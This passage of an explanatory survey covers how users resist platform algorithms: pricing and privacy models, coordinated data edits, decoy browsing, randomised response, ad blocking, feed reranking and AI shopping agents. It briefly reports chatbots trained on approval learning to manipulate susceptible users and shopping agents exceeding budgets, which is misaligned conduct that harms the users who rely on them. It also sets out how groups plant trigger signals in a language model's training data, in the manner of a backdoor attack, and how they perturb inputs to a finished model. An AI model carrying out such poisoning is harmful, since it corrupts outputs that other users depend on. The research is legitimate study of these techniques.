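Now suppose past customers can hide their first purchase for free. Each of them would rather pay the price for new customers, so they all hide. But the seller expects this and knows that some of its apparent new customers value the product highly, so it charges $50 both times.

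The table applies the formulas in an earlier version of the paper, *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, to this example. The buyers' gain is the total value of what they buy minus what they pay.

| Cost of hiding | First price | Second price, known customers | Second price, others | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $50 | None known | $50 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| $28.57 | $28.57 | $57.14 | $28.57 | $4,490 | $3,469 |
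| Too high for anyone | $30 | $60 | $30 | $4,500 | $3,250 |

Someone who values the product at $80 gains $70 over the two rounds if nobody can hide, but only $60 if everyone can hide for free. With free hiding, people who value it at $30 to $50 stop buying it altogether.

When everyone hides, the seller gains because having no purchase records works like a binding promise not to use them against its customers. Buyers then no longer need a low first price to make up for a high second one.

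Buyers do best when hiding costs just enough that nobody bothers. The seller can't charge known customers more than $28.57 extra, because they would then hide. Since nobody is hiding, the people paying the lower price really are new customers, so the seller has a reason to keep that price low.

These results depend on buyers planning ahead. If they didn't, the seller could charge $50 the first time, then $50 to known customers and $25 to everyone else. It would earn $5,625, more than it earns when everyone hides.

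Retraining isn't necessary here either, because the seller in the model works out in advance who will hide. A seller that adjusted its prices only after observing sales might also raise the price for new customers once it noticed how many of them would pay more.

### Prices based on personal data

Whether a person gains by revealing data also depends on competition and on how much they must reveal. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) finds that in a competitive market, consumers are better off if they can simply choose whether to be tracked. With a monopoly, they need to be able to choose how much to reveal in order to benefit. Someone who values a product at $40 gains nothing by proving that, because a monopolist can then charge them $40. If they could prove only that they value it at less than $50, the monopolist might charge everyone in that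 group $25.

In practice, sellers may have reasons not to personalize prices. When Bergemann and colleagues wrote their paper, merchants on Amazon very rarely did so, although prices varied widely over time and between places. The researchers suggest that using customers' data to set prices for a whole market may be more profitable, because data that expose individuals cost more to acquire.

The car insurer did use individual data to set prices. No other company had its drivers' monitoring scores, so it could charge safe drivers less than its rivals did and still profit more from them. According to the NBER summary, the insurer could have earned more by offering a larger discount for joining the monitoring program and then passing on less of the savings when drivers renewed. Charging drivers extra for refusing monitoring was another way to raise enrollment.

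## What users can do by coordinating

One person's data barely affects a model trained on millions of people, but a group that edits its data by a shared plan can change the model considerably. Suppose a website for freelancers uses a model to tag résumés with skills. If one person inserts a small dash after every 20th word, the model will learn nothing from it. But if a hundred people do so and all claim to be database administrators, the model may learn to treat the dashes as a sign of that skill, and then anyone who adds them can get the tag.

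### Why a rare signal lets a small group succeed

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) analyse plans of this kind. A group of users, the collective, makes up a fraction α of the population, and each member edits their data by the same rule. The platform then trains on a mixture:

training data = α × edited data + (1 − α) × ordinary data

To plant a signal, each member adds it to their résumé and attaches the label that the group has chosen. The collective's success, S, is the share of all résumés that would get this label if someone added the signal to them. Hardt and colleagues prove that

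S ≥ 1 − (1 − α)/α × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε]/(1 − 2ε) × ξ

- α is the collective's share of the training data.
- ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already carry the signal.
- Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over the chosen one, in the ordinary data, for a résumé with the signal. It is 1 if such a résumé always has some other label.
- ε measures how far the model's label probabilities are from the best fit to the data. It is 0 for the best possible classifier and must be below 0.5.

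Suppose the platform trains the best possible classifier on a million résumés, and 5,000 of them come from the collective. One in 10,000 ordinary résumés already carries the signal, always with another label. The formula gives 1 − 199 × 1 × 0.0001, so the collective succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The collective can do this with 0.5% of the data because its 5,000 résumés only have to outnumber the hundred or so others that carry the same signal, not all 995,000 others. In the worst case, those hundred could outweigh the collective's 5,000 on only about 2% of résumés. If the signal were a word that appeared in one résumé in 100, the collective would face nearly 10,000 competing examples, and the formula would give no guarantee.

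The table shows how large a collective has to be for the formula to guarantee 90% success under the same assumptions. A smaller group may still succeed.

| Ordinary résumés that already carry the signal | Size of collective |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |

When users can't choose their own label, as is often the case, only members who already have the chosen label add the signal, so the platform receives fewer edited examples. If every kind of résumé in the ordinary data has at least a 10% chance of having the chosen label, the guarantee for the group of 5,000 falls from 98% to 82%.

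### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested these predictions on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag the résumés with up to ten IT skills, using 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. As their signal, they inserted a rarely used dash after every 20th word.

When the collective could change both the text and the label, it reliably controlled the model with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, which was roughly 1% of the dataset for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, the model reliably included the skill in its list but didn't reliably rank it first.

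The researchers suspected that the text-only collective was struggling because the data contained strong evidence for other skills. They randomly changed some of the labels to weaken that evidence, and the collective did much better. It also did better when the model trained for longer, as the formula predicts, because a model that fits its data more closely also learns the planted pattern more closely. The spacing of the dashes had little effect on the collective's success.

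A collective can also try to make a model ignore a feature, which is closer to hiding. For example, video makers might not want a video's length to affect its ranking. In the strategy that Hardt and colleagues analyse, each member submits the label that would be most likely if the video's length were unknown. Suppose that knowing the length changes the probability of a label by at most one percentage point on average. The formula for this strategy then guarantees 90% success only if the collective includes about 17% of users, because the group now has to outweigh ordinary data about every video.

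The members must also pool their data to estimate what the platform would predict without that information. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) develops guarantees that a collective can calculate from its pooled data before it acts.

### Promoting a song by placing it well

Groups of users can sometimes influence recommendations with very small edits. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied how fans could promote a little-known artist by each adding one song to a playlist. The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to suggest the next songs for a playlist, and trained it on a public set of a million Spotify playlists.

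Adding the song at the same position in every playlist achieved little. The service recommends only the songs at the top of its ranking, so a song that comes just below the cut-off for many playlists gets no recommendations from any of them. The fans did much better when they followed either of these rules:

- Put the new song directly after the least popular song in the playlist. So few playlists contain that song that one new example can change what the model expects to come next.
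- Put the new song directly before the song that appears most often in the group's playlists. This concentrates the fans' examples on similar sequences of songs, which can lift the new song above the cut-off there.

With as few as 60 playlists, fans could get the song recommended up to 25 times as often as expected from its share of the training data. At that rate, a group with 0.01% of the playlists would get its song into 0.25% of recommendation lists. The song would get about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data.

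Other listeners' recommendations got only slightly worse. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced a relevant song. The displaced songs came from artists of varied popularity, so the loss did not fall on any single competitor.

This experiment took place outside any live service, but Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, describe large grassroots movements on social media that encourage people to boost content by interacting with it.

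### Drivers who log off and couriers who decline

Some workers coordinate to change what an algorithm does within minutes, without anyone retraining it. In *Hands on the Wheel* (2017), Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson described Uber drivers who used online forums to arrange to log off at the same time. The apparent shortage of drivers caused the app to raise fares. In 2019, the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, did this shortly before flights landed. They waited for the app to add $10 or more to the fare, then logged back on.

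A ride-hailing company could defend itself by ignoring sudden mass log-offs, but its prices would then respond more slowly to real shortages. The drivers also have to trust one another, because anyone who stays online can pick up a passenger while the others wait.

Couriers for DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, faced a similar problem in a campaign called #DeclineNow. The organisers asked couriers to turn down any order that paid less than $7. DoorDash offers a rejected order to another courier for slightly more money, so repeated rejections raise the pay. But a courier who turns down an order at $4 may lose it to someone outside the campaign who accepts it at $5.

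Dorothee Sigg, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner modelled this in *Decline Now* (2025). In their model, the campaign always raises the average courier's earnings, but participants benefit only if there aren't many more couriers than orders. With a large surplus, couriers outside the campaign take most of the orders. The researchers suggest that couriers organise into shifts to reduce the surplus.

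### How platforms can respond

A company that suspects a collective is active can look for its signal. In the earlier example with a million résumés, suppose a filter removes 90% of the collective's résumés before training. The remaining 500 outnumber the 100 ordinary résumés with the signal, so the formula still guarantees about 80% success. If the filter removes 99%, only 50 remain, and the guarantee disappears.

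Rare signals are more powerful, but they are also easier to notice. Once the company knows the signal, it can delete the dashes from every résumé before the model processes it, without having to find the members. The company loses almost nothing by doing this, because the dashes contain no useful information. The collective can agree on a new signal, but every member has to learn it and edit their résumé again before the next training run.

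The playlist strategy would be harder to filter because each playlist differs from the original by one song, and fans often add songs anyway. A streaming service would also have less reason to respond, since the fans barely reduce the quality of its recommendations.

A platform can also weaken a collective by training its model with differential privacy, which limits how much the model can depend on any one person's data. The platform caps how far each example can move the model's parameters and adds random noise to the result. The cap weakens each member's influence, and the noise partly hides what the members are pushing for together.

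In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) tested how stricter privacy affects collectives, using simulations on résumés, bank records and two sets of images. In all four cases, stricter privacy meant a collective had to be larger to succeed. But it also made the platform's model less accurate. The researchers conclude that a company can't use stricter privacy to block a sizeable collective without making its model uncompetitive.

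They also warn that a platform could use privacy as an excuse to weaken collectives, though they found no evidence that any has. Members may want some privacy themselves, because it makes them harder to identify. In the researchers' simple model, some privacy can therefore be better for a collective than none.

Other training methods can help a collective. In *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (2024), Omri Ben-Dov and co-authors studied methods that try to improve a model's performance on the groups it serves worst. Such methods can give extra weight to examples the model gets wrong. If these include the collective's examples, the collective can have more influence than its size would suggest.

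The clearest evidence of how real companies respond comes from *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. Workers in this industry have used fake GPS locations, swapped accounts and logged off together. According to the managers, platforms notice such tactics, interpret them and then experiment with changes. Because platforms later close the gaps that workers exploit, resistance can strengthen the system that controls them.

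Platforms react differently to different tactics, and an arms race need not end with one side in control. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models institutions and users who keep adapting to each other at different speeds. In one scenario, the shares of honest users and moderate institutions keep rising and falling between intermediate and high levels. The users adapt as a population, without a shared plan, so the model doesn't show how long an organised group could keep an advantage.

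### When several groups act at once

Real campaigns often have rivals. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the formula for planting a signal by adding a penalty for competition. With the best possible classifier, the penalty is:

overlap × (combined size of groups with a different target / size of this group)

The overlap is an upper limit on how often one group's edited data carry another group's signal. Suppose a group with 0.5% of the résumés competes with a group that has 1%. If they never use the same signal, the smaller group keeps its guarantee of 98%. If 10% of the larger group's résumés carry the smaller group's signal but with a different label, the penalty is 0.1 × 2, and the guarantee falls to 78%. If both groups want the same label, there is no penalty.

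Groups can coexist if they choose different signals, but they can't always coordinate that choice without revealing their plans. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues provide a guarantee that each group can calculate with little or no knowledge of the others, although it has to be more conservative when the group knows less.

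*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes an experiment with pairs of groups, in which each group inserted its own character into résumés to get a particular job label. The researchers report that two groups can hurt or help each other, depending on how they edit their résumés.

Mistakes within a group can have a similar effect. Some members will forget the dashes or use the wrong character, and their data may then compete with everyone else's. According to *Sync or Sink* (2025), heavy noise can cut a collective's success from 100% to just under 60%.

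### Changing the inputs to a finished model

Planting a signal works only if the platform trains on the edited data, and a company can put this off or use older data. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) propose an alternative in *Test-Time Collective Action*. They imagine a photo-sharing site whose model labels some people's pictures less accurately than others', so that fewer people find them. The affected users can respond in four steps:

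1. Members send public pictures to the site's model and record its answers. Each person can send only a limited number, so they pool their results.
2. They train their own models to imitate these answers.
3. They use the imitations to find one faint pattern for each type of picture that makes the model more likely to label that type correctly.
4. Members whose pictures the site often mislabels add the right pattern before they upload them.

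In tests on three sets of images, modestly sized groups closed most of the gap in accuracy. People who tried to fix each picture on their own needed up to 308 times as many total queries to do as well. Even a group of five to ten could use fewer queries than its members would alone, because it builds its imitation of the system only once and can then reuse the patterns.

The users act after the company has trained its model, as with a disguise worn in front of a camera. The company can respond by restricting queries or replacing the model, and the group may then have to start again. Members also need to know the correct label, and they could choose to use a wrong one. Bhange and colleagues adapted the method from attacks that cause models to make mistakes, and a group of sellers could use similar patterns to get their goods mislabelled.

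### Free-riding, trust and misuse

People may want a collective to succeed but leave the work to others. Hardt and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A member gets a benefit equal to the collective's success, S, and pays a cost, c. Someone who doesn't join still gets a fraction γ of the benefit, so joining is worthwhile only if

S − c > γS, or S > c/(1 − γ)

Suppose the collective's success is worth 1 to a member and half that to an outsider, and membership has a cost of 0.2. If the collective succeeds 30% of the time, a member gains 0.1 on average and an outsider 0.15, so members have a reason to leave. If it succeeds 60% of the time, a member gains 0.4 and an outsider 0.3. Members do better than outsiders when the success rate is above 40%. The collective can then sustain itself, but someone may have to pay or persuade the first members to join.

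A secret signal gives people a reason to join, because only members know how to use it. But each new member might tell the platform or sell the secret. A public signal doesn't rely on trust, but anyone can copy it without helping to plant it. Fans of a little-known artist benefit from the artist's success whether or not they edited a playlist (γ is close to 1). They probably take part because it takes little effort or because they enjoy helping.

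Members also have to trust the organisers. Pooled playlists or résumés can reveal a lot about the people who supplied them, and an organiser could direct the group towards a goal that members didn't choose.

Collective action that needs few people is easy to abuse, because one person with 125 fake accounts can plant the same signal as 125 freelancers. The technique is much like what security researchers call a backdoor attack, which plants a hidden trigger in training data. Hardt and colleagues argue that collectives differ because their members are real users pursuing legitimate interests that conflict with the platform's. But real users can still harm other users. If unqualified people use the dashes to get a database administrator's tag, they may take work from those who earned it. A group that corrects the site's mistakes about its own members has a stronger case.

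### Leaving together

A group can also stop supplying data. When one person leaves a platform, their friends' posts still reveal information about them, but if the friends leave too, the platform loses that source of new data. Moving to another platform together also lets people keep in touch. The ACA Workshop's *About the workshop* lists the coordinated move of users from X, formerly Twitter, to Bluesky as an example of collective action.

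In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors measured how much users' willingness to leave social media depends on whether others leave too. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks.

| | Payment needed to leave alone | Amount they would pay for everyone to leave |
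|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

On average, students wanted a substantial payment to leave TikTok or Instagram while their peers stayed, but would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave. The researchers estimated that 64% of the TikTok users and 48% of the Instagram users were worse off because the apps existed. Many seemed to stay mainly to avoid missing out on what others were doing.

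The answers concern a four-week break among students, so they don't show what a permanent departure would be worth to the general public.

Students who want everyone to leave still need a way to leave at the same time. They could sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough of their friends have signed, so nobody risks leaving alone. They would still have to trust one another not to return, and those with the most friends outside the group would have the least reason to sign.

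## Tools that users can run themselves

Anyone can install a browser extension without joining a collective. How long such a tool keeps working depends largely on how well the platform can counter it by retraining. Decoy tools send out false activity, which a platform can learn to recognise. Randomised response adds a known amount of noise to each answer, which no later model can remove. Ad blockers and feed reorderers alter content after the platform has sent it, so to counter them the platform has to change what it sends or refuse to serve the user. AI agents make choices for the user, and sellers can learn what influences those choices.

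| Tool | What retraining can do | Main cost to the user | Can the platform detect it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy activity | Learn to discount the decoys | Slower browsing, false interests on file | Often | A browser that allows the extension |
| Randomised response | Nothing, unless answers repeat | Less accurate service | Yes, but this doesn't weaken it | A question with fixed answers |
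| Ad blocker | Very little | Broken pages, refused videos | Often | A browser that allows blocking |
| Feed reorderer | Change which posts are available | A short delay, a server that sees the feed | Probably | Access to the feed through a browser |
| AI agent | Help sellers appeal to the agent | Mistakes, fees | Often | Permission to use the site |

### Decoy searches and clicks

TrackMeNot is a Firefox extension that hides a person's web searches among false ones. It takes phrases from the web and sends them to search engines, imitating how a person searches (Howe and Nissenbaum, 2008). People downloaded it more than 350,000 times in roughly its first two years.

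EFF, an American digital rights group, called the search-obfuscation tool TrackMeNot "wholly ineffective" at its stated purpose. Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the privacy of web search based on query obfuscation*, found that a search engine could defeat it with standard machine-learning classifiers and a short history of the user's earlier searches. Those searches help the search engine pick out the user's real queries, just as old unaltered photographs help a facial recognition system identify someone who later starts cloaking their pictures.

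Howe and Nissenbaum's *Engineering Privacy and Protest* describes a later tool, AdNauseam, which hides advertisements and also simulates clicks on them. If someone appears to click on everything, their clicks reveal little about what they want. The tool depended on the Chrome extension store, which belonged to Google, an advertising company, and Google removed it. In a post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, AdNauseam's makers guessed that Google's real objection was to a new feature that spared advertisements on sites that promised not to track visitors.

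Both tools choose decoys without checking whether they work. Zhang, Psounis and colleagues (2021), in *HARPO*, built one that learns which decoys do most to distort a profile:

1. The researchers generated thousands of artificial browsing histories and recorded how real trackers responded. Oracle, then a large data broker, let people see the interests it had assigned to them, and advertisers' bids were visible in the browser.
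2. They trained models to imitate those responses.
3. They trained HARPO against the imitations by trial and error. It earned a reward whenever a fake page visit made the profile less accurate, and they could add a penalty for using the same page repeatedly.
4. A browser extension then loads the chosen pages in the background, between the user's real visits.

The researchers tested HARPO on the real trackers, with fake visits making up about one in ten. They compared it with simplified versions of AdNauseam and of TrackThis, a Mozilla tool that opens a prepared list of pages. The table shows the share of interests in the resulting profiles that were absent from the profile without decoys.

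| Tool | Artificial histories | Histories from real AOL users |
|---|---|---|
| AdNauseam (simplified) | 12.9% | 5.5% |
| TrackThis (simplified) | 32.7% | 13.0% |
| HARPO | 43.2% | 45.1% |

HARPO mostly added false interests and left the true ones in place. With the artificial histories, it changed an average of 5.2 interests per profile, but only 1.3 of those changes were removals. Advertisers' bids rose sixfold, from $0.29 to $1.82 per thousand views. The higher bids show that the decoys misled advertisers, but a person who wanted to hide an illness might still have it on their profile.

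It is harder for a tracker to exploit a user's true interest if it has falsely recorded the same interest for many other people. Suppose ten of a tracker's 1,000 users read about an illness because they have it. If 90 healthy users make convincing decoy visits to the same pages, only one visitor in ten is ill, so the healthy users' decoys protect the ten who are.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a tracker could spot the decoys by training a detector on browsing histories with and without them. The simplified AdNauseam and TrackThis were the easiest to detect. HARPO offered more privacy at the same risk of detection, but adding more decoys generally made each tool easier to detect. The detector only judged whether a history contained decoys, so the test doesn't show how well a tracker could pick out the fake visits and delete them.

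Trackers have other ways to detect these tools. For example, websites can check whether a page is open in the background. Data brokers often keep browsing records for 12 to 18 months, so they can also run a better detector on old visits later.

HARPO has little effect on a computer's performance. It increased processor use by about 5%, memory use by 4% and loading time by a fifth of a second per page. A false interest can itself be harmful if it suggests an illness or a debt, but users can tell HARPO to leave some interests alone. In a test with five protected interests, HARPO altered an average of 0.12 of them, compared with 0.71 without the protection, and distorted the other interests at least as much as before.

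The tool's main weakness may be that it relies on data about how trackers respond. When the researchers trained it on Oracle's profiles and tested it on advertisers' bids, the bids only doubled. If a tracker showed users nothing about their profiles, the tool would have to learn from trackers that do.

### Noise with a guarantee

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 as a way to ask people embarrassing questions. Suppose an app asks whether a user has a certain illness. The user tosses two coins in private and gives a false answer only if both land heads, so they tell the truth with probability 3/4.

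Someone with the illness therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and someone without it says yes with probability 1/4. A yes makes the illness three times as likely relative to its absence:

new odds = old odds × (3/4) / (1/4) = old odds × 3

If the platform already thought there was a 10% chance, the answer raises it to 25%, because the odds triple from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9. A more powerful model can't learn more from the answer, because only the truth and the coin tosses affected it. This holds even if the platform knows the exact procedure for tossing the coins, whereas a decoy fails once the platform recognises it.

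This is a simple case of differential privacy, which can also weaken collectives. It is usually measured by ε, where e^ε is the largest factor by which a report can shift the odds. Here that factor is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

The platform can still learn about its users as a group. If a share p of them have the illness, the share who say yes will be about

1/4 + p/2

So if 30% of 10,000 users say yes, about 10% have the illness. The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if everyone had answered honestly. A platform that only wants totals can accept the noise, but one that wants to personalise its service will treat many people wrongly. A quarter of the healthy users will have reported an illness, which could be costly if an insurer treats the answers as true.

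The protection weakens each time the app repeats the question and the user tosses new coins. Five yeses multiply the odds of illness by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which raises the chance from 10% to 96%. The five answers won't always agree, but the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

The user can avoid this by tossing the coins once and giving the same answer every time. RAPPOR, which Úlfar Erlingsson and co-authors described in 2014 and Google used to collect statistics from Chrome, stores and reuses a noisy answer in this way. It then adds more noise to each report so that the unchanging answer can't be used to track the user.

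Randomised response works best for a single sensitive question that the user answers once. Feeds are much harder, because people reveal the same fact in many ways. Someone might search for an illness, watch videos about it and join a support group. If they add noise to only one of these, the others still reveal the illness. Adding independent noise to all of them makes the feed worse, and each additional signal still weakens the protection. Randomised response also does nothing about what friends and similar users disclose.

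### Ad blockers and the websites that fight them

An ad blocker checks each request a page makes, and each element it displays, against a list of rules for recognising advertisements, and blocks or hides whatever matches. Volunteers maintain the best-known list, EasyList. Learning more about a user's tastes won't get an advertisement past the filter, so the website has to disguise the advertisement or punish the user for blocking it.

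Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, argued that users had good reason to expect to win this contest. They described four situations:

1. The user sees advertisements.
2. The user blocks them.
3. The website detects the blocker and can withhold its content.
4. The user's software disables the detector as well.

The website can try to return from the fourth situation to the third by disguising its detector. But it can't disable the blocker, because browsers give extensions more power than web page code. An extension can even hide itself by reporting false information to the page.

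Storey and colleagues also pointed out that the law requires advertisements to be recognisable to people. A blocker could therefore ignore a page's code, which is easy to scramble, and instead look for the word "Sponsored" or a standard advertising icon. They built such a blocker, and about 30,000 people were soon using it.

*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) showed that software doesn't recognise advertisements as people do. Changes to advertisements, labels and ordinary content that people would barely notice misled all seven visual detectors tested. Some changes hid an advertisement from the blocker. Others made the blocker remove something harmless, which would reveal that the visitor was using an ad blocker. In one attack, a picture posted by one Facebook user made the blocker hide another user's post.

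Ad blockers that recognise images reverse the roles in photo cloaking, because the advertiser alters the image and the user has the model that must recognise it. Unlike most people who cloak their photographs, the advertiser can download the model and test an advertisement against it before publishing. The blocker then has to decide almost instantly. However, an updated blocker doesn't have to undo its earlier failures, which gives it an advantage over a person whose old photographs are still online.

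Tramèr and colleagues' results weaken the argument based on labelling law, but not the argument that the user's software has more power than the page. The second argument assumes that users control their browsers. Storey and colleagues acknowledged that browser makers funded by advertising might not cooperate, but expected that enough others would.

Google has since restricted Chrome extensions. Under the old system, Manifest V2, a blocker could examine each request and decide what to do with it. Under Manifest V3, it has to give the browser a limited set of rules in advance. Google says this protects people from malicious extensions. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome disabled Manifest V2 extensions for ordinary users in July 2025, and Google set 31 August 2026 as the date for removing the last of them from its store. Manual do Usuário, a technology site, reports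 that Edge and Opera have signalled they will follow, while Firefox and Safari will continue to support the old system.

So far, the change seems to have done less damage than many users feared. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared old and new versions of four popular blockers on 114 websites and found no significant loss in how well they blocked advertisements or trackers. One new version blocked more trackers than its predecessor. Fixed rules may limit blockers more on a site that keeps changing how it delivers advertisements, and an average over ordinary websites wouldn't show this.

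YouTube is the most prominent case. Adblock (2026), a Swedish website, reported in November that YouTube warns on its help page that it may stop videos for people who block advertisements. These users can allow advertisements, pay for a subscription or keep the blocker and accept the risk. Some browsers have made blocking a selling point. MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads on iPhone and Mac* (2026) notes that Brave and Opera already had similar features. DuckDuckGo relies on lists from the volunteers behind uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, who update them as YouTube changes its advertisements.

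Users can therefore still block advertisements if they are willing to change browsers and volunteers keep up with the changes. The law could change this. The publisher Axel Springer has spent years trying to stop Adblock Plus in the German courts. Its case under competition law failed in 2018, and two Hamburg courts then rejected its copyright claim, according to heise online's *Copyright*. But in July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice sent the copyright case back to the higher Hamburg court. FSFE (2025), a free-software group, explains that the judges thought an ad blocker might infringe a publisher's rights in the program code of its web pages.

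### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

A browser extension can also rearrange the posts a platform sends. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension that did this for 1,256 people on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. When a participant opened their feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and the server returned the posts in a new order.

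An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that when the extension pushed the hostile posts far down one group's feed for a week, these participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. Their feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while those of a group that saw more such posts cooled by about 2.5 points. Opening the feed took about three seconds longer, but three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

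*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) kept a similar extension running for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. It tested five ways of reordering, replacing or adding posts on 9,386 people. Polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations on average, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X. For someone who wants to escape a platform's choices, it matters more that the extension could alter the feeds for half a year without the platforms' cooperation.

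A browser extension gives users limited control. It can demote posts, but it can promote only those it can obtain. To show people more hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, so their participants' phone apps still showed the original order. The user must also trust whoever runs the server, which receives everything in the feed.

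The platform also keeps learning while the extension is running. If a user no longer sees hostile posts, they no longer click on them, and the platform may start sending fewer. The user would then see fewer on their phone as well. But the platform may also infer the wrong preferences from the user's behaviour, because it has no record of which posts the user saw first.

The researchers chose the new order in both experiments, but other tools let users choose it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions one that lets people reorder their feeds according to 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. With *Bonsai* (2025), users describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and preferences, which users can correct, and the system then collects and ranks posts. It can do this because Bluesky, the social network it works with, lets outsiders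 build their own feeds.

Platforms can offer similar tools with far more posts to choose from. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes an AI agent that works inside a platform's own ranking system and changes the feed on request, but the user has to trust the platform to carry out the request faithfully.

### AI agents that act for the user

An AI agent can browse, compare and bargain on someone's behalf, which could spare them much of the work of behaving strategically. It can check prices repeatedly without tiring and ignore tempting recommendations, but it may not choose well.

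In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and co-authors let agents shop in an artificial online store where the researchers could vary each product's position, price and labels. The agents favoured certain positions on the page, as people do with search results, but the favoured positions differed between models. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and prefer those the store endorsed. Sellers could sometimes gain a large share of sales by rewording a product's description.

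A seller that learns to exploit a popular agent can exploit everyone who uses it. An update can also suddenly change the agent's preferences, even when its users still want the same things.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and co-authors at Microsoft, simulated a market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search system gave them good options. But the agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu and co-authors, found that some agents bargaining for buyers exceeded their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals.

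People with better agents can also gain at the expense of people with worse ones. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic described a market in which its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. When some employees had a stronger model, they got better results, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice. The experiment was small, and the participants worked for the company that made the agents, but it suggests that people may not realize they need a better agent.

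An agent also needs access to the sites it uses. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent can shop for users, and accused it of disguising the agent's visits as a person's. A site that can recognise agents could block them or show them different prices.

Most agents are themselves adaptive systems, and the companies that own them may earn money from sellers or from keeping users engaged. An agent may know more about its user than any single shop does, because it sees their budget, instructions and the offers they turn down. If the company trains it on users' approval, it may learn to seek approval instead of good results. Chatbots trained this way have learned to manipulate susceptible users. A person could reduce this risk by running an agent on their own device, with a model that changes only when they choose to update it, but they would then have to notice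 for themselves when sellers had learned to exploit the agent.

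## Platform design and legal rules that limit what is learned

Users resist the platform with decoys, cloaks and organised campaigns. Many of these would be unnecessary if the platform limited what it learned from users or how it used that information. It has some reason to do so, because people who click to influence an algorithm produce misleading data, as the horror fan did by ignoring comedies.

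### Trustworthy algorithms

In the 2023 paper that introduced this example, Cen and colleagues call an algorithm κ-trustworthy for a user if it meets two conditions:

1. strategic user's long-run payoff ≤ naive user's long-run payoff
2. naive user's long-run payoff ≥ κ

The first means that the user gains nothing by planning ahead. The second guarantees a naive user a minimum benefit, κ.

The horror fan's service fails the first condition because ignoring comedies raises the share of the feed the fan likes from 60% to about 80%. If the service added a horror-only setting, the fan could choose it, click freely and still like 80% of what they saw. The service would then meet both conditions for any κ up to 0.8.

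The second condition is necessary because an algorithm can remove the incentive to strategise by being useless. If a site recommended only videos that everybody disliked, nobody could improve their feed by clicking differently. A chronological feed is a milder case. Its order doesn't depend on what users click, so they have no reason to hold back clicks, but much of it may not interest them.

Cen and colleagues give three reasons why users behave strategically. A user may not fit any of the platform's types. Their needs may change in ways the platform can't observe, as when someone who usually buys everyday clothes needs an outfit for a special occasion. Or the algorithm may overreact, for example by filling the feed with a topic after one click.

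They propose letting people switch freely between several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds, and making it easy to report a bad match so that users don't have to work around it. Many defences against evasion make it harder, but these reduce what users gain from it. Suppose ignoring comedies improves the horror fan's feed by 20 points, but the effort and missed films are equivalent to losing 5. If a feedback button provided 16 of those 20 points for almost no effort, ignoring comedies would add only 4 more, which is less than the 5 lost, so the fan would stop.

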